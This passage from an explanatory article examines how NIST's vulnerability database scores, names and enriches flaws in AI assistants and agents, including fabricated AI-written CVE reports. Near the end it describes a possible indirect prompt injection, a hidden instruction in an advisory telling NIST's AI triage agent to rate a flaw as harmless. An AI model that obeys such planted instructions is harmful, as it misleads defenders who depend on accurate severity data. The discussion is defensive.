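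Just Security, an online publication on law and policy, objects that the new model risks creating a two-tier system. Companies that sell vulnerability data can fill some of the gaps, but their coverage is uneven, and customers lose a shared reference. That loss seems greater for unusual flaws, because security teams have less experience of their own to rely on.

The fourth change affects any vendor that keeps its advisory up to date. If an old attack starts working again after a model update and the vendor adds this to the CVE record, the new text will appear in the NVD. However, an analyst may not reconsider the score unless someone tells NIST why the change matters.

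NIST had announced no new priorities by late November 2026. NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* lists other changes to its data. In April, NIST corrected about 4,500 CVSS 4.0 scores, 19% of those in the database, after a calculation error had made them too high. Since June, the data feeds have included CISA's SSVC values and the list of affected products from each CVE record. The NVD's web pages have shown both since 26 August.

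### Which AI products are inside the priorities?

The first group covers flaws that attackers have exploited, so a flaw in any AI product could qualify if it has a CVE ID. The NVD aims to enrich the record for such a flaw within one business day of CISA adding it to its catalogue. Federal agencies must then repair the flaw within two weeks, which makes little sense for a hosted assistant that only the vendor can repair.

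Software is in the third group if it has a component that runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, or performs a function critical to trust. The last of these also covers software that operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. NIST has to interpret these terms for AI agents, so the table gives likely results.

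| Product | Likely to be a priority? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant used by a federal agency | Yes | The government uses it, whether or not it is critical software |
| The same assistant, used only by private firms | Uncertain | It can read private data, but other software controls access to that data |
| Coding agent that runs commands | Probably | It has direct access to computing resources |
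| Volunteer's trading agent that runs as root | Probably | It runs with elevated privileges, though its developer may not have intended that |
| Shop chatbot with no tools | No | It has little access to anything, and no agency uses it |

The second row is the most awkward because an office assistant for private firms can leak as much as one for government. The private-sector assistant could be called critical because it reads strangers' email while holding an employee's access, which could count as operating outside normal trust boundaries. An analyst might disagree if she takes "privileged access" to mean administrators' tools. A vendor or customer can avoid the argument by requesting enrichment.

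A smaller AI product is also less likely to attract requests. If nobody asks, its record may have only the CNA's score and weakness type, along with any mistakes in them, such as the apparent confusion of CWE-1427 with CWE-427.

### Why a scanner cannot find a hosted assistant

Security scanners need product names that programs can compare. The NVD uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme whose official dictionary NIST maintains. In simplified terms, a CPE name for one version of Django looks like this:

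```
cpe:2.3:a:djangoproject:django:5.2.7:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
```

The `a` stands for application, and the next three parts are the vendor, product and version. An asterisk means any value. NVD analysts combine these names with version ranges into match criteria, such as every Django version from 5.2 up to but not including 5.2.8. A scanner compares these criteria with the software it finds on a company's computers.

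An analyst can write a CPE name for a hosted assistant too, with a hyphen to show that the version does not apply. But the scanner has nothing to inspect, because the assistant runs on the vendor's computers. Even if a customer gave the scanner a list of its subscriptions, the name would match both before and after the vendor fixed the flaw, so the scanner could either warn every customer indefinitely or warn none.

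The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag on a CVE record can explain why a scanner found nothing, but customers cannot determine from the tag whether the assistant was vulnerable while they were using it.

Conventional software is also difficult to name. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms and manual work. Olandt favoured package URLs, which identify a piece of software by its type, name and source. Package URLs would suit an open-source coding agent, which people download from a known place, but not a hosted assistant.

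NIST has begun to revise CPE and held a workshop on it in June 2026. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists the aims as describing hardware better and applying lessons from more than a decade of use. The stated aims do not include hosted services.

### What CISA's programme adds

CISA started an enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, after the NVD began to fall behind. According to *CVEs*, from the German technology site heise online, CISA received authority to add its results directly to CVE records. It does not send them to NIST to supplement the NVD.

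CISA first gives each flaw its SSVC values. It examines a flaw further if the technical impact is total, if an attacker could automate the attack, or if a proof of concept exists or attackers are already exploiting it. For these flaws, it adds a CWE type, CVSS score or CPE name where the CNA left one out and there is enough evidence. It puts its additions in a separate part of the record and never overwrites the CNA's data.

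The hostile email that steals files would get this further attention because a researcher had a proof of concept. If the vendor supplied no score, CISA might provide one, as it did for Django. If the vendor had already supplied a score and a weakness type, CISA would leave both unchanged, even if they were doubtful. The customer would gain the SSVC values, which help in judging urgency but not in deciding whether the vendor's 5.3 should have been 7.5.

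The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that CISA and the NVD had access to the same public information and did nearly all the same enrichment work, at a cost of about $200,000 in wasted effort since May 2024. CISA can fill in a field the NVD left empty, but it cannot find out which files an assistant could read if the vendor hasn't published that.

In September 2026, CISA proposed a framework to improve the quality of CVE records, with record content as one of its four areas. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), security consultant Cian Heasley said little would change soon because the framework sets no deadlines. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 said in the same article that fixing records at the source is critical. This applies particularly to hosted assistants, because only the vendor has the missing facts.

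### More records, and some invented ones

SC Media reported a forecast of about 96,000 new CVE records in 2026, more than twice the number NIST enriched in its best year. AI tools that find flaws are part of the reason. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum on the tools' effects, and many participants described a sharp rise in reports, including duplicates and false positives. Several said obviously bad reports were disappearing because AI-written ones now look professional even when they are wrong.

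Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued there that this growth is not a catastrophe. He said that more organisations are finding and documenting flaws, and that only a small fraction of those flaws need urgent action. That small fraction is a good reason for NIST to set priorities, but it does not help an analyst decide whether a plausible report is true.

A case from the same week shows how hard that can be. Someone created a GitHub repository and published advisories there for dozens of supposed flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database program. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 of the advisories and concluded that 54 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug with unverified details.

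JFrog's researchers tested six SQLite advisories by building the named versions from source and running the supposed exploits with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the exploits worked. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that developers added years after the version it named, and another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. Yet the NVD entries for two of the reported flaws had scores of 9.8, and Berger says CISA agreed with the critical ratings.

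MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Coopersmith explained that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign IDs for other people's code trust whoever requests an ID to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money, software or details to check themselves.

NVD analysts do not actively test vulnerabilities, according to NIST's description of the NVD, last updated in June 2024. Berger therefore overstates their earlier role when he describes them as a safety net that validated CVE records before 2024. A careful analyst might have noticed an impossible line number, but was not required to run the exploit.

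A fabricated report of prompt injection in a hosted assistant would be harder to expose than the SQLite claims, which JFrog could refute because anyone can download every old version of the code. If a researcher sends the reported email to the assistant and nothing happens, the report may be false, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, or the attack may work only one time in fifty. Only the vendor could check its logs and old models, and it has a stake in the result.

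Many genuine AI flaws also show Berger's warning signs, which include no confirmation from the vendor, no link to a code change, empty product data and references to code that does not exist. A true report about a hosted assistant will usually have no public code change or version range, and no confirmation if the vendor rejects it. A company that filtered out records with these signs would discard some real leaks along with some made-up flaws.

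### AI agents as NVD analysts

NIST hopes that automation will help it catch up. It is developing V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September presentation on an AI agent workflow at the NVD, including early results from its use.

Two talks at the July forum suggest how NIST should use such a tool. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models may give more useful severity assessments when they rate each CVSS attribute against defined criteria than when they produce a number directly. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models often recognise the right family of weakness but choose the wrong type within it. People have the same difficulty with CWE-74, CWE-77 and CWE-1427, so an AI agent may make the same mistakes faster.

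The agent would also read advisories written by strangers. An advisory could contain a hidden instruction to rate the flaw as harmless, which would be an indirect prompt injection against the NVD's own tool. Galinkin warned that people can manipulate automated triage. In a safe design, the agent could suggest ratings, but a person would have to compare them with the advisory's visible text before publication.

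### What sound scoring would require

In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. The request contained 30 questions, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). For flaws in AI assistants, four additions would help most.

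NIST could publish a short guide for its analysts on rating common AI cases. It might state that asking an assistant a question counts as user interaction, that a hostile file in a downloaded project is a local attack, and that a language model is not a security authority. Ideally FIRST would write these rules, since it owns CVSS, but NIST could start with its own practice. The guide would settle some arguments about EchoLeak without any change to the CVE record, though it would not tell analysts what an assistant could read.

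A CNA can already identify a hosted product by dates and describe the vulnerable settings in the record. The NVD now republishes the list of affected products, so customers could see those dates there too. Automatic matching is harder because CPE has no field for the period when a service was vulnerable. An analyst could put a date in the version field, but a scanner would treat it as an installed version. A better tool would compare the dates with a customer's subscription and settings, then report, for example, that the customer used the assistant with automatic sending turned on between 2 March and 9 June.

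A CNA can already put a vendor's test results, including an attack's success rate, in the scenario attached to a CVSS score. But software cannot reliably compare free text across records, so the CVE Program would need to agree on named fields for details such as the number of attempts, the number of successes and the model build. Records can already hold assessments other than CVSS, such as CISA's SSVC values.

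The NVD can already display scores from different organisations, as it did for EchoLeak, but readers see two vectors without an explanation of why they differ. An analyst could add a sentence to the scenario explaining that she set Scope to Unchanged because the public description showed no second security authority. For a two-line advisory, she could publish the mildest and harshest vectors and label them as a range, which would be more honest than publishing only the worst case. NIST would have to change its scoring policy to do this, and many scanners would probably still display only one number.

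| Addition | Possible in the present CVE record? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for rating AI cases | Yes, they need no new field | NIST or FIRST has to write them |
| Dates and configurations for people to read | Yes | CNAs have to supply them |
| Automatic matching of hosted services | No | CPE or a replacement, and the customers' tools |
| Success rates as text | Yes | CNAs have to supply them |
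| Success rates that programs can compare | Not in a standard form | The CVE Program has to define the fields |
| Two scores with reasons | Yes, as text | NIST's scoring policy |
| A clear link between flaws in one attack chain | Not adequately | The way records describe relationships |

The last row comes from the July forum, where Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said that CVE information should better describe how attackers combine flaws. Suppose a CNA gives one ID to a flaw in an assistant's search tool and another to a flaw in its chat window. Each flaw might look minor alone, but a customer would need to know that together they let a stranger steal a password-reset code.

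NIST could start with the rating rules and the reasons, because both mainly require its analysts to write down decisions they already make. Even with better fields, the analysts would need access to the assistant, or a report from an independent tester who had it, to verify a vendor's success rate. Until they have either, the record should at least name who ran the trials, so that a customer can tell a vendor's own figure from an outsider's.
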